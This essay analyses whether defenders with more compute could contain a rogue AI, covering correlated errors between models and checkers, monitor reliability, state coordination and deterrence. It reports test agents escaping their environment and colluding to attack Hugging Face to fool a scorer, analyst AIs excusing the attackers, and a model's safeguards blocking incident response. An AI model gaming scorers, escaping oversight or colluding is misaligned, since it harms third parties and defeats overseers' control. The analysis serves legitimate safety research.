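*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 10 percent of false claims and a checker that accepts 5 percent. Both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time if their errors are independent, and 5 percent of the time if the model also accepts every false claim the checker accepts. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5 percent.

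Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that rate rose slightly.

More capable models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they are more accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated link between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

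All of this evidence concerns models' mistakes rather than their aims. Two models can fail the same math problem because it is hard, without sharing a plan. Misaligned aims could be more or less correlated than errors. But the results are a good reason not to assume that models are independent just because different companies sell them.

Real diversity would have to begin in training. Carlsmith expects some correlation to persist between generations of a model, between versions with different final training, and between companies that use similar techniques. He thinks that if two companies train and align their systems in notably different ways, one company's AI is more likely to stay aligned when the other's goes wrong. The companies would probably also need different training data, with little of it written by the same earlier models.

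If one alignment method is clearly the best, diversity means that some defenders use a worse one. Suppose defenders replace the checker in the example with one that has a correlation of only 0.1 but accepts 15 percent of false claims. Both models would then accept the same false claim about 2.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than before.

### Carlsmith's global vulnerability condition

Defenders would be in what Carlsmith calls a "global vulnerability condition", in which humans keep their power only because they manage to restrict what AIs can do, because AIs with a real chance of taking power choose not to, or both. He distinguishes this from local vulnerability, where an AI might, for instance, manipulate its own training but could not take over the world.

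Carlsmith thinks the world may well avoid the extreme case, in which a single AI has a decisive strategic advantage. But his optimism depends on other powerful AIs restraining the strongest one. Relying on those AIs is itself a form of global vulnerability, and he expects this reliance to be much harder to avoid.

The AIs guarding another AI might collude with it, but people could lose control even if they didn't. Suppose company A's best model goes rogue and people ask company B's best model for help. If B's model then goes rogue for unrelated reasons, people have lost control of both, although neither model helped the other. But if B's model fails a year after A's, people have that year to learn from the first failure.

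Defenders can be vulnerable to their own AI systems without being betrayed by them. Many armies could overthrow their own governments but don't, either because the soldiers don't want to or because they expect to fail. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with $10 million and a life on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how she feels about stealing and how much she fears getting caught, so she may decide not to even if she isn't perfectly moral.

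The best reply to the relocation objection may therefore be that superior power can restrain the defenders' own AI as well as rogues. An imperfectly aligned system may stay loyal if the other systems would probably defeat it, but this requires those systems to be loyal when it defects. If all of them have the same fault and each expects the rest to defect, none has much reason to fear failure. The restraint therefore works much better against isolated faults than against correlated misalignment.

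### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what investigators from METR and Redwood Research found. The roughly 1,200 cooperating agents mentioned earlier had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that included some problems that may have been impossible, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

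OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack peaked. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to identify its own agents as the source.

*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that three investigators had six days on site to study text equivalent to about 10,000 novels, so they used AI agents to analyze it. These agents sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view and excused what they had done. One failed to identify an attacker's conduct clearly as malicious. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was a message board where the attackers were plotting.

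OpenAI supplied $400,000 of credits for this analysis, so the analysts may well have been OpenAI models too. Their shared origin could be the explanation, but an AI that reads thousands of pages written by attackers might also pick up their assumptions whoever built it. There is no sign that the analysts meant to deceive anyone, and the human investigators noticed the problem. But defenders who relied on such reports without checking them could badly underestimate a rogue AI.

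Hugging Face had a different problem. Its security team first tried a model from a leading American company, but the model's safeguards blocked the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* identifies the company as OpenAI. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers to analyze more than 17,000 log entries. According to Forrester, the analysis took hours instead of days.

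The American model was following its developer's safety rules, which didn't fit the emergency. This isn't the disloyalty that critics of containment fear. But it means defenders can't count even a well-behaved AI toward their strength unless they also have permission to use it when an attack comes.

Several experts warn against reading much into the incident. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI lowered its own safeguards, built a poor test environment and then described its failure as proof of its models' power. She says the models got out because "someone left the door open". The cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley told Live Science that people had rewarded the models for reaching an objective, relaxed the usual controls and underestimated what would happen. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also blames neglected engineering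 and denies that the models had any intent.

There are other reasons for calm. According to a company statement quoted by Defense One, the tendency to break into systems is over 100 times lower in the setup that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The known damage to Hugging Face was limited. Defensive AI also worked in part. Hugging Face said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the breach, Scientific American reports.

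Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts several of these points but argues that this was still a misaligned AI going rogue, even if in some sense it was only doing what OpenAI had told it to do. That seems right, because bad engineering explains why the agents could get out but not why hundreds of them joined an attack on another company. Klonick also wrote in July, a month before the investigators published their findings on the scale of the cooperation.

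Still, the agents were trying to raise a test score, not gain lasting power, so the attack is weak evidence that a defender's AI would change sides in a war. It is stronger evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice what its own AI is doing. In Carlsmith's terms, this was a local vulnerability, and people had time to find the cause and improve their monitoring.

### How reliable must defensive AI be?

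Barak wants AI to follow its rules with as many "nines" of reliability as the stakes require, where five nines means 99.999 percent. Commercial aviation has about seven, with roughly one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to reduce deaths per kilometer traveled about a hundredfold. Barak doesn't think AI developers have that long. Their target is also less clear, since an AI can go wrong in many more ways than a flight can.

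How reliable the defenders' AI systems must be depends on whether people can undo their mistakes. Suppose AI monitors make a million decisions a day about whether to block a suspicious program. At 99.999% reliability (five nines), they would make ten mistakes a day, which is tolerable if staff can reverse them. If each mistake could give an attacker control of a weapon, even 99.99999% (seven nines) would be far too low, because the monitors would make such a mistake about every ten days.

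Testing can establish reliability of this kind. About 300,000 independent trials without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that an AI fails less than once in 100,000 trials under the same conditions. But an AI waiting for a good opportunity to rebel could pass every trial. A long record of good behavior is therefore much better evidence of competence than of loyalty.

Checking for contradictions has a similar weakness. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check works even when nobody knows the right answer. But a model that consistently gets the answer backwards will pass, and a competent liar would presumably take care to be consistent too. Gorbett and colleagues also find that training on both claims can make errors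 harder to catch with this check, because the model contradicts itself less.

### Could weaker or narrower systems be enough?

Defenders might avoid some of these problems by giving sensitive work to AI that has little reason to seek power. Carlsmith thinks systems without long-term goals could do a lot of useful work. An AI doesn't need such goals to look for backdoors in code or judge whether a proposed action is suspicious. If its goals don't extend beyond its current task, it has little use for power it would gain later. Humans could do some of the work too, as could ordinary software whose behavior they can verify.

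But Carlsmith also expects that tightly restricting a superintelligence would take a lot of thinking at roughly its own level. Weaker systems are most useful where checking is easier than doing. A simple program can verify a formal proof that it could never have found, but it can't verify that a plan to rebuild a country's power grid has no hidden purpose. The Hugging Face case is a modest success for a weaker system, since GLM 5.2 helped to reconstruct an attack led by a more advanced OpenAI prototype. But reconstructing an attack from logs is much easier than stopping one in progress.

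Trusted systems could also help build stronger ones. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that developers may be able to create AI good enough to replace the most trustworthy people. On this view, that AI could then align a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

Each step from one AI system to the next may be small, but there could be many steps. If each has an independent 98 percent chance of preserving the right aims, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is only 82 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it is 99 percent. A later system might correct an earlier system's mistake, but one that had inherited bad aims might pass them on deliberately. Every defender descended from it could then have the same fault. Developers could limit this danger by keeping several lines of AI separate, but they would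 have to align each line from scratch.

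## Would states and firms act in time?

In the inequality D > kA, D counts only the compute that defenders use for defense. Most of the world's compute does other work, such as recommending advertisements, and doesn't count toward D even if the AI running on it is perfectly loyal. The owners of that compute would have to notice a rogue AI, agree on a response and carry it out before the rogue AI grew too strong to contain.

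### Rules that bind one side

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) doubts that defenders would manage this even with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. If some people have well-behaved AGI and somebody else lets a bad one loose, he expects the good AGI to fail in many scenarios.

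One of his reasons is that attack may be easier than defense. Another is that people won't fully trust even a good AGI, so they will limit what it may do. A third is that a rogue AI can do whatever works, while responsible owners will obey the law and hesitate to use their AI aggressively.

Suppose a rogue AI and a defending AI discover the same flaw in software that hospitals use. The rogue AI can break into every hospital that night. The defending AI could break in first and repair the flaw, but in most countries that would be a crime. So its owners tell the manufacturer, the manufacturer writes an update, and each hospital installs it when its staff have time.

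Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve the problem, so he considers more drastic remedies. Governments could forcibly stop everyone from building AGI. Defenders could put a friendly AGI that doesn't let humans correct it in charge of defense. Or people might build an enormous defense system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He thinks all of these are unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to try them and partly because imperfect execution could itself be disastrous. People seem especially unlikely to accept putting an AGI in charge, because they couldn't undo the decision if it turned out to be less friendly than they had thought.

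But the law also helps defenders. A cloud company can close an account for breaking its terms of service, and a court can order a bank to freeze money. Courts can also permit what would otherwise be a crime. After hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete the intruders' tools from hundreds of them without telling the owners first. That is close to what the defending AI in the example would need to do. However, the court acted more than five weeks after Microsoft made the attacks public.

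Defenders can also be more cautious when the rogue is small. Suppose legal limits and human approval make defensive compute only a fifth as effective, which is equivalent to multiplying k by five. If k was 10, defenders facing a rogue with 1 percent of the world's compute would now need more than 50 percent instead of 10, and they probably couldn't get that much. Against a rogue with 0.1 percent, they would need 5 percent instead of 1, which they could manage. This calculation no longer applies when approval takes longer than the attack. If a committee takes a week to approve a countermeasure and the attack takes a day, the defenders will lose however much compute they have.

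Defenders could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on what their AI may do alone. For example, it might freeze any suspicious account for 24 hours, while only people could close the account for good. Mistakes would do little harm, and nobody would have to trust the AI very far. This is probably the most practical answer to Byrnes, but it covers only measures that defenders can undo. It doesn't cover cutting the power to a city, because a blackout can kill people.

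### Who pays?

States would also have to decide who pays. Suppose containing a rogue AI costs 10, in any unit, and success is worth 4 to each of five states. Together they gain 20, twice the cost. But a state that pays alone gets 4 for its 10, so none will. If several states share the cost equally, the results are:

| States that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each state that doesn't pay |
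|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | (none) |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

When all five states pay, any one of them could gain 4 instead of 2 by letting the other four pay. This is the free-rider problem. It has a limit, because states still come out ahead when only three pay, but not when only two do. If exactly three are paying and one stops, the other two will stop as well, so each of the three has a reason to keep paying.

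The greater danger may be that all five states delay for months, each trying to be one of the two that don't pay. If the rogue AI doubles every 3 months and the cost of containing it doubles too, then in 3 months the cost will equal the five states' combined gain. They might value success more by then, but they would have to pay twice as much for it.

A state with enough at stake would act alone. If success were worth 12 to the United States, it could contribute the whole 10 itself and still gain 2. This is plausible, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and would have a lot to lose.

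Shutting a rogue AI out of data centers is a different problem, because the AI needs only one country to run in. Suppose each of the five states must spend 2 to clear its own data centers, and the AI survives if any state fails to. No state can free-ride on the others, but a state that pays while another doesn't wastes its 2. Each state should pay only if it sees a better than even chance that the other four all will. If it gives each of them an independent 80 percent chance of paying, the chance that all four do is 41 percent, so it doesn't pay. At 90 percent each, the chance is 66 percent, so it pays. Inspections that reassured each state about the others could therefore get all five to pay without changing anyone's costs. They wouldn't help with a state that profited from the rogue AI, as some states once did from privateers.

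### From the first alert to recovery

A response to a rogue AI would have roughly six steps, and no single organization controls all of them:

| Step | Who has the means | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developers, cloud companies, victims' security teams, intelligence agencies | Companies on their own systems; agencies within legal limits |
| Attribute | Developers, who hold the logs; outside investigators | Police and courts, which can demand the logs |
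| Decide | Executives and heads of government | Executives over their own products, governments within their borders |
| Cut off resources | Cloud companies, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, network operators | The same companies under their contracts; courts and governments by order |
| Remove the threat | Owners of the affected computers, police, armed forces | Owners; police with a warrant; abroad, the local government |
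| Recover | Operators of the damaged systems | The same operators, with governments setting priorities and often paying |

Private companies have most of the means to contain misaligned AI, while governments have most of the power to compel action. Nobody has the authority to decide for the whole world.

The order of the steps isn't fixed. A cloud company can freeze a suspicious server without knowing whose AI is on it. But if the AI has copies elsewhere, the freeze warns them. Investigators would rather find all the copies first and shut them down together, which gives the AI more time. They can wait if it is growing slowly. If the first four steps take eight weeks, an AI that doubles every three months grows by about half in that time, while one that doubles every week grows to 256 times its original size.

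Defenders may never be able to finish the fifth step. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a leading model also normally leaves many copies on many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival state. For a dangerous AI that can spread on its own, he cites a RAND study of extreme measures such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He warns that even these might not be enough, since some data centers, for instance, are shielded against such pulses.

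Containment can succeed even if copies of the AI survive, as long as they stay weak, so the fourth step matters more to its advocates than the fifth. Companies can carry out the fourth step quickly, but they would be cutting off paying customers, possibly the wrong ones. A government that wanted companies to act on weak evidence would probably have to promise to cover their losses.

### Threats a rogue AI might ignore

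States usually try to prevent attacks by threatening to punish the attacker. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continuing its ordinary work at 20, and deletion at 0. If people will delete it after a failed rebellion, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 20 percent.

The threat is much weaker if the AI expects its developer to replace it soon. If behaving well is worth only 1 to the AI, a chance of success above 1 percent is enough to make a takeover attempt worthwhile. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that wants to survive and expects deletion anyway may prefer a poor chance of takeover to certain defeat. A harsher threat won't help, since the AI has almost nothing to lose. Defenders could instead make good behavior worth more, for example by promising to preserve a retired model. If that raised the value of behaving well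 from 1 to 30, the AI would need a chance of success above 30 percent. But the promise would work only if the AI believed it and cared about being preserved.

Some AIs wouldn't consider the threat of retaliation at all. The same essay suggests that an early rogue AI might be overconfident, or might pursue a smaller goal without much understanding of the wider world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, and it is hard to see how the threat of retaliation would have deterred them.

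This partly helps containment. An AI that expects replacement has a reason to rebel early, while it is still weak, and according to the essay, it is plausible that the first threats will be at or below humanity's level. Superior power works best against rogues like these. Threatening people also still works. A court can freeze the bank accounts of a company that rents servers to a rogue AI, and the prospect of prison can deter the company's directors.

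### How governments could lose the means to respond

In his August 2026 paper, Barnett, who works at MIRI, focuses mainly on an earlier stage. He asks whether governments that came to see AI development as unacceptably risky could still restrain it. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that undermined the threshold. States would inspect one another to check compliance.

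He describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose this option. Some concern hardware, since chips may spread too widely to track or someone may learn to fool the monitoring. Others would make the threshold useless, for example if better methods let developers train a dangerous model on small clusters. A dangerous model might already exist, or have escaped. The rest are political. Societies may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against restraint, states may refuse inspections, leaders may be unwilling to enforce the rules, and the United States and China may go to war.

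Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. All five are technical: progress in algorithms, new kinds of AI, and the development or release of dangerous models, including ones that can run on their own. Three of the four reversible ones are political. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but algorithms published in the meantime will remain public.

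The paper argues from trends and doesn't test how governments behave. Some of the trends, such as chip smuggling, are well documented, but others are very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, 100 chips would be enough in a little over six years at the lower rate, and in less than two at the higher rate. Governments would plan very differently for these two cases. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That follows only if the early measures have few drawbacks. Some of his do, such as requiring new chips to report their location. Steering small buyers toward rented chips would have a bigger drawback, because it would leave even more of the world's AI compute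 in a few companies' hands.

Barnett wants to prevent dangerous models from being built because controlling them afterwards is much harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running one may take only a few, so governments would have to watch even small clusters. Containment by superior power starts after his plan has failed, but it would still use many of the same tools. Defenders can't cut off a rogue AI without knowing where the chips are and who is using them.

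Barnett and Barak disagree about how to judge the danger from untracked chips. Barnett grants that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, but he worries about the absolute number of chips elsewhere, because a fixed number could be enough to train a catastrophic AI. On Barak's view, a fixed number matters less each year as the defenders' supply grows. Barnett is right if the resulting AI could do irreparable harm whatever resources its opponents had, that is, if k is enormous. If k is moderate, the untracked share of the world's chips matters more than the number of untracked chips.

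Barnett also worries that leaders might be unwilling to use force against a state that broke the rules. He answers that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be frightened enough to enforce the agreement. That seems plausible for leaders who signed willingly, but less so for their successors, who might not share that fear.

### The European inquiries

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI had escaped during testing and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its AI had done the same to three other organizations. Senior Commission officials responded on July 31 that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI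 Systems* (2026).

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its new powers in late August, to demand security information from some of the most advanced developers. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations might open that month or be delayed until January.

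Nearly five months after Hugging Face announced the break-in, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. This is weak evidence about how it would act in an emergency, because the attacks were over and an inquiry that could end in a fine of 3 percent of a company's annual sales ought to be careful. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and ask companies to take specific measures, which might be faster than a formal investigation.

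There is more reason to worry about how the EU would learn of an incident. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but it isn't clear how serious they must be. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The attack on Hugging Face was reportable, but future incidents may not be, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Some lawyers also think the Act's research exemption covers testing, and in both companies' cases the AI escaped during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nonetheless considers the rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The institutions are also very new. The scientific panel set up under the Act met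 in person for the first time on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### The American response on cryptography

The US government moved faster, and less openly, when AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been under way since the summer and that the administration asked the companies to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA disputes that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

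On December 2 the government publicly urged organizations to switch to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not mention a pause.

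This is the closest real case to Barak's hope that the friendly side will discover a dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. It went well in some ways, since the companies came forward and standards for safer encryption already existed. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which had planned to take several years to switch, now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and local governments will surely take longer. If a rogue AI found the same weaknesses this winter and could exploit them, most of the internet would still be using the old encryption.

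The public warnings were also confusing. In one notice, the NSA described the discoveries as a serious danger to the encryption protecting sensitive data. The same day, three agencies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the conflicting messages rattled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements. A few days of confusion did little lasting harm because nobody had to act within hours, but conflicting instructions to cloud companies during an attack would be much worse.

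The episode also suggests that the government can do more than its public record shows. VandeHei reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. But much of this capacity seems to depend on that one agency and on companies' cooperation. In this case the companies knew what they had found and had good reasons to report it. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI couldn't have alerted anyone for the first week, because it didn't know the attackers were its own.

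## Can the defenders' dominance last?

States and firms strong enough to overpower a rogue AI are also strong enough to overpower people. AI systems that can find and shut down an illegal data center could do the same to a political opposition, and their owners would still have them after the emergency ended. Rogue AI is easiest to suppress when a few actors hold most of the power and work together, but protecting people from those actors requires several independent powers that can resist one another. Suppression and protection can coexist, since two equal states can each be far stronger than any rogue AI. However, the states would have to stay roughly equal through decades of rapid change without going to war.

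### Should a few actors monopolize the strongest AI?

Supporters of concentration worry about weapons that are cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against. AI might design such weapons, and better algorithms make it cheaper every year to train an AI that could. If nobody intervenes, they argue, someone will eventually build a misaligned superintelligence or use an obedient one to create a plague. The offense-defense ratio k for such weapons would be so high that extra defenders wouldn't help much. Supporters therefore conclude that whoever gets superintelligence first, probably the United States and China, must keep everyone else from building it without permission. Ordinary people could still use AI for purposes such as developing medicines, but only through systems that the authorities had checked.

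The risk grows with the number of owners, even if each is careful. Suppose every owner of an unrestricted superintelligence has an independent 1 percent chance each year of losing control of it or using it for mass murder. The chance that at least one owner does either in a given year is about 2 percent with two owners and 63 percent with a hundred.

Supporters of concentration accept that broad defenses such as air filters would help. But they argue that the defenses would have to work against every cheap weapon, and that somebody would have to hold a monopoly at least until they were in place. A government can release a restricted model later but can't recall one that people have already downloaded, so this is a good argument for delay, though a weaker one for a permanent monopoly.

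Any group able to enforce such a monopoly could also use its power for other purposes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead of China, partly for safety. He thought a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to work on alignment, and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home too. An AI that always obeyed the president would fire on a crowd if ordered to, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

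A bid for monopoly could also start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" to mean the United States using its AI to undermine other countries' survival, which their governments might fear. A government that expects this may prefer to attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that it would: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's program, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. They still think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see the other's AI improving itself very fast.

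A monopoly might not last anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI companies could not reliably stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a small lead might not be enough to dominate. Both points make a global tyranny less likely, but the risk of theft also makes a monopoly less useful against rogue AI, since a stolen model can spread further.

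Some people who accept the case for concentration want a few AI systems under broad political control. A legislature could vote on the systems' priorities, or the systems could consult digital proxies for every voter. The danger of a coup would be greatest early, when a handful of executives and officials could secretly train an AI to be loyal to them. Legislators would therefore need to be able to inspect the project from the start.

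This is more attractive than a simple monopoly, because many people can share control of a few AI systems. But the vote matters only if the AI obeys it. With so few systems, one hidden fault could turn most of the defenders' compute against them. Legislatures also rely on officials and soldiers to disobey illegal orders. If AI does their jobs, its designers have to build it to refuse such orders.

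Some supporters of concentration think even the worst case would be tolerable, because superintelligence might make good lives so cheap to provide that even a slightly altruistic ruler would provide one for everybody. That may be true, but people would then depend on the ruler's goodwill and have no way to replace him.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to prevent a monopoly on AI by making it too dangerous to attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a standoff in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

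A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not rely on its promises not to use such weapons, so they would have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they would also be able to. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most labs have poor security. If every state understands this, none should try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

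The saboteurs might start by secretly corrupting a model during training, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only if all else failed. Starting at the bottom of this "escalation ladder" gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI. One example would be a fleet of thousands of AIs designing their own successors.

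An intelligence recursion is also a likely way to lose control of AI, since people would have little oversight of what the AIs were designing. A state has as much reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence if it expects the AI to escape as if it expects the AI to obey. MAIM could therefore stop states from creating a rogue superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues also propose nonproliferation measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

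But MAIM offers little help against a rogue AI that is already loose, because the rogue has no flagship data center to threaten. MAIM could even weaken containment. If the United States and China hold each other's best systems at a fixed level, they also limit the AI they could use for defense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and hardware to keep improving in the meantime, until developers can pass that level without big data centers. Small developers, or a hidden rogue, could then catch up with the defenders.

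Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI can progress in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Threats of sabotage may also not be credible. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

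Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preemption, not retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which didn't depend on Iran striking first. They also think deterrence can work without precise red lines. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. These are good answers about red lines and retaliation, but China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

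The other main criticism is that sabotage might not do enough damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. In war games that its author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND added that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going.

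Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the program costs 10, and sabotage would destroy the program but do no other harm. The state should try to build it if the program has more than a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage. To deter the state, its rivals would have to be able to stop the program at least nine times in ten, or threaten something much worse than its loss. Such a threat would increase the danger of war.

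Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, for instance at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily than research inside a lab, but an earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

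For MAIM to work, states would have to leave their own projects exposed. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable standoff requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and states could deliberately increase both abilities. The superpowers did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defenses. But American policy may go the other way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear AI deterrence posture a significant gap in American strategy, and recommends threatening sanctions and other penalties against countries that steal or sabotage American AI. If those threats worked, they would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

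### What would a race do to safety?

If states neither agree to hold back nor deter one another, they may race. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States would then face three dangers. It might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. If humans lost control of the AI, every country would lose, including the one that finished first.

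A race makes the third danger worse because careless development is faster, so the strongest AI tends to come from the developer that has done the least to align it.

Leaders may knowingly accept the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

MAIM is supposed to prevent such a race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could encourage dangerous training too. A state in a long standoff needs AI that strongly favors it, polices its rivals and can prevail over a powerful enemy. Training AI for this could easily make it seek power. However, states might train their AI in much the same way without MAIM, and MAIM would at least give researchers more time to work on alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which effect would be larger.

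They also compare what a state gains from racing and from holding back. The table gives their numbers for the view of people who favor racing, along with their own revision:

| The rival | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from racing, on the pro-racing view | Payoff from racing, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | 0 | 2 | 1 |

On the pro-racing view, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the 3 each they get if neither races to the 2 each they get if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because they think a race is very dangerous. They also lower the payoff from racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone.

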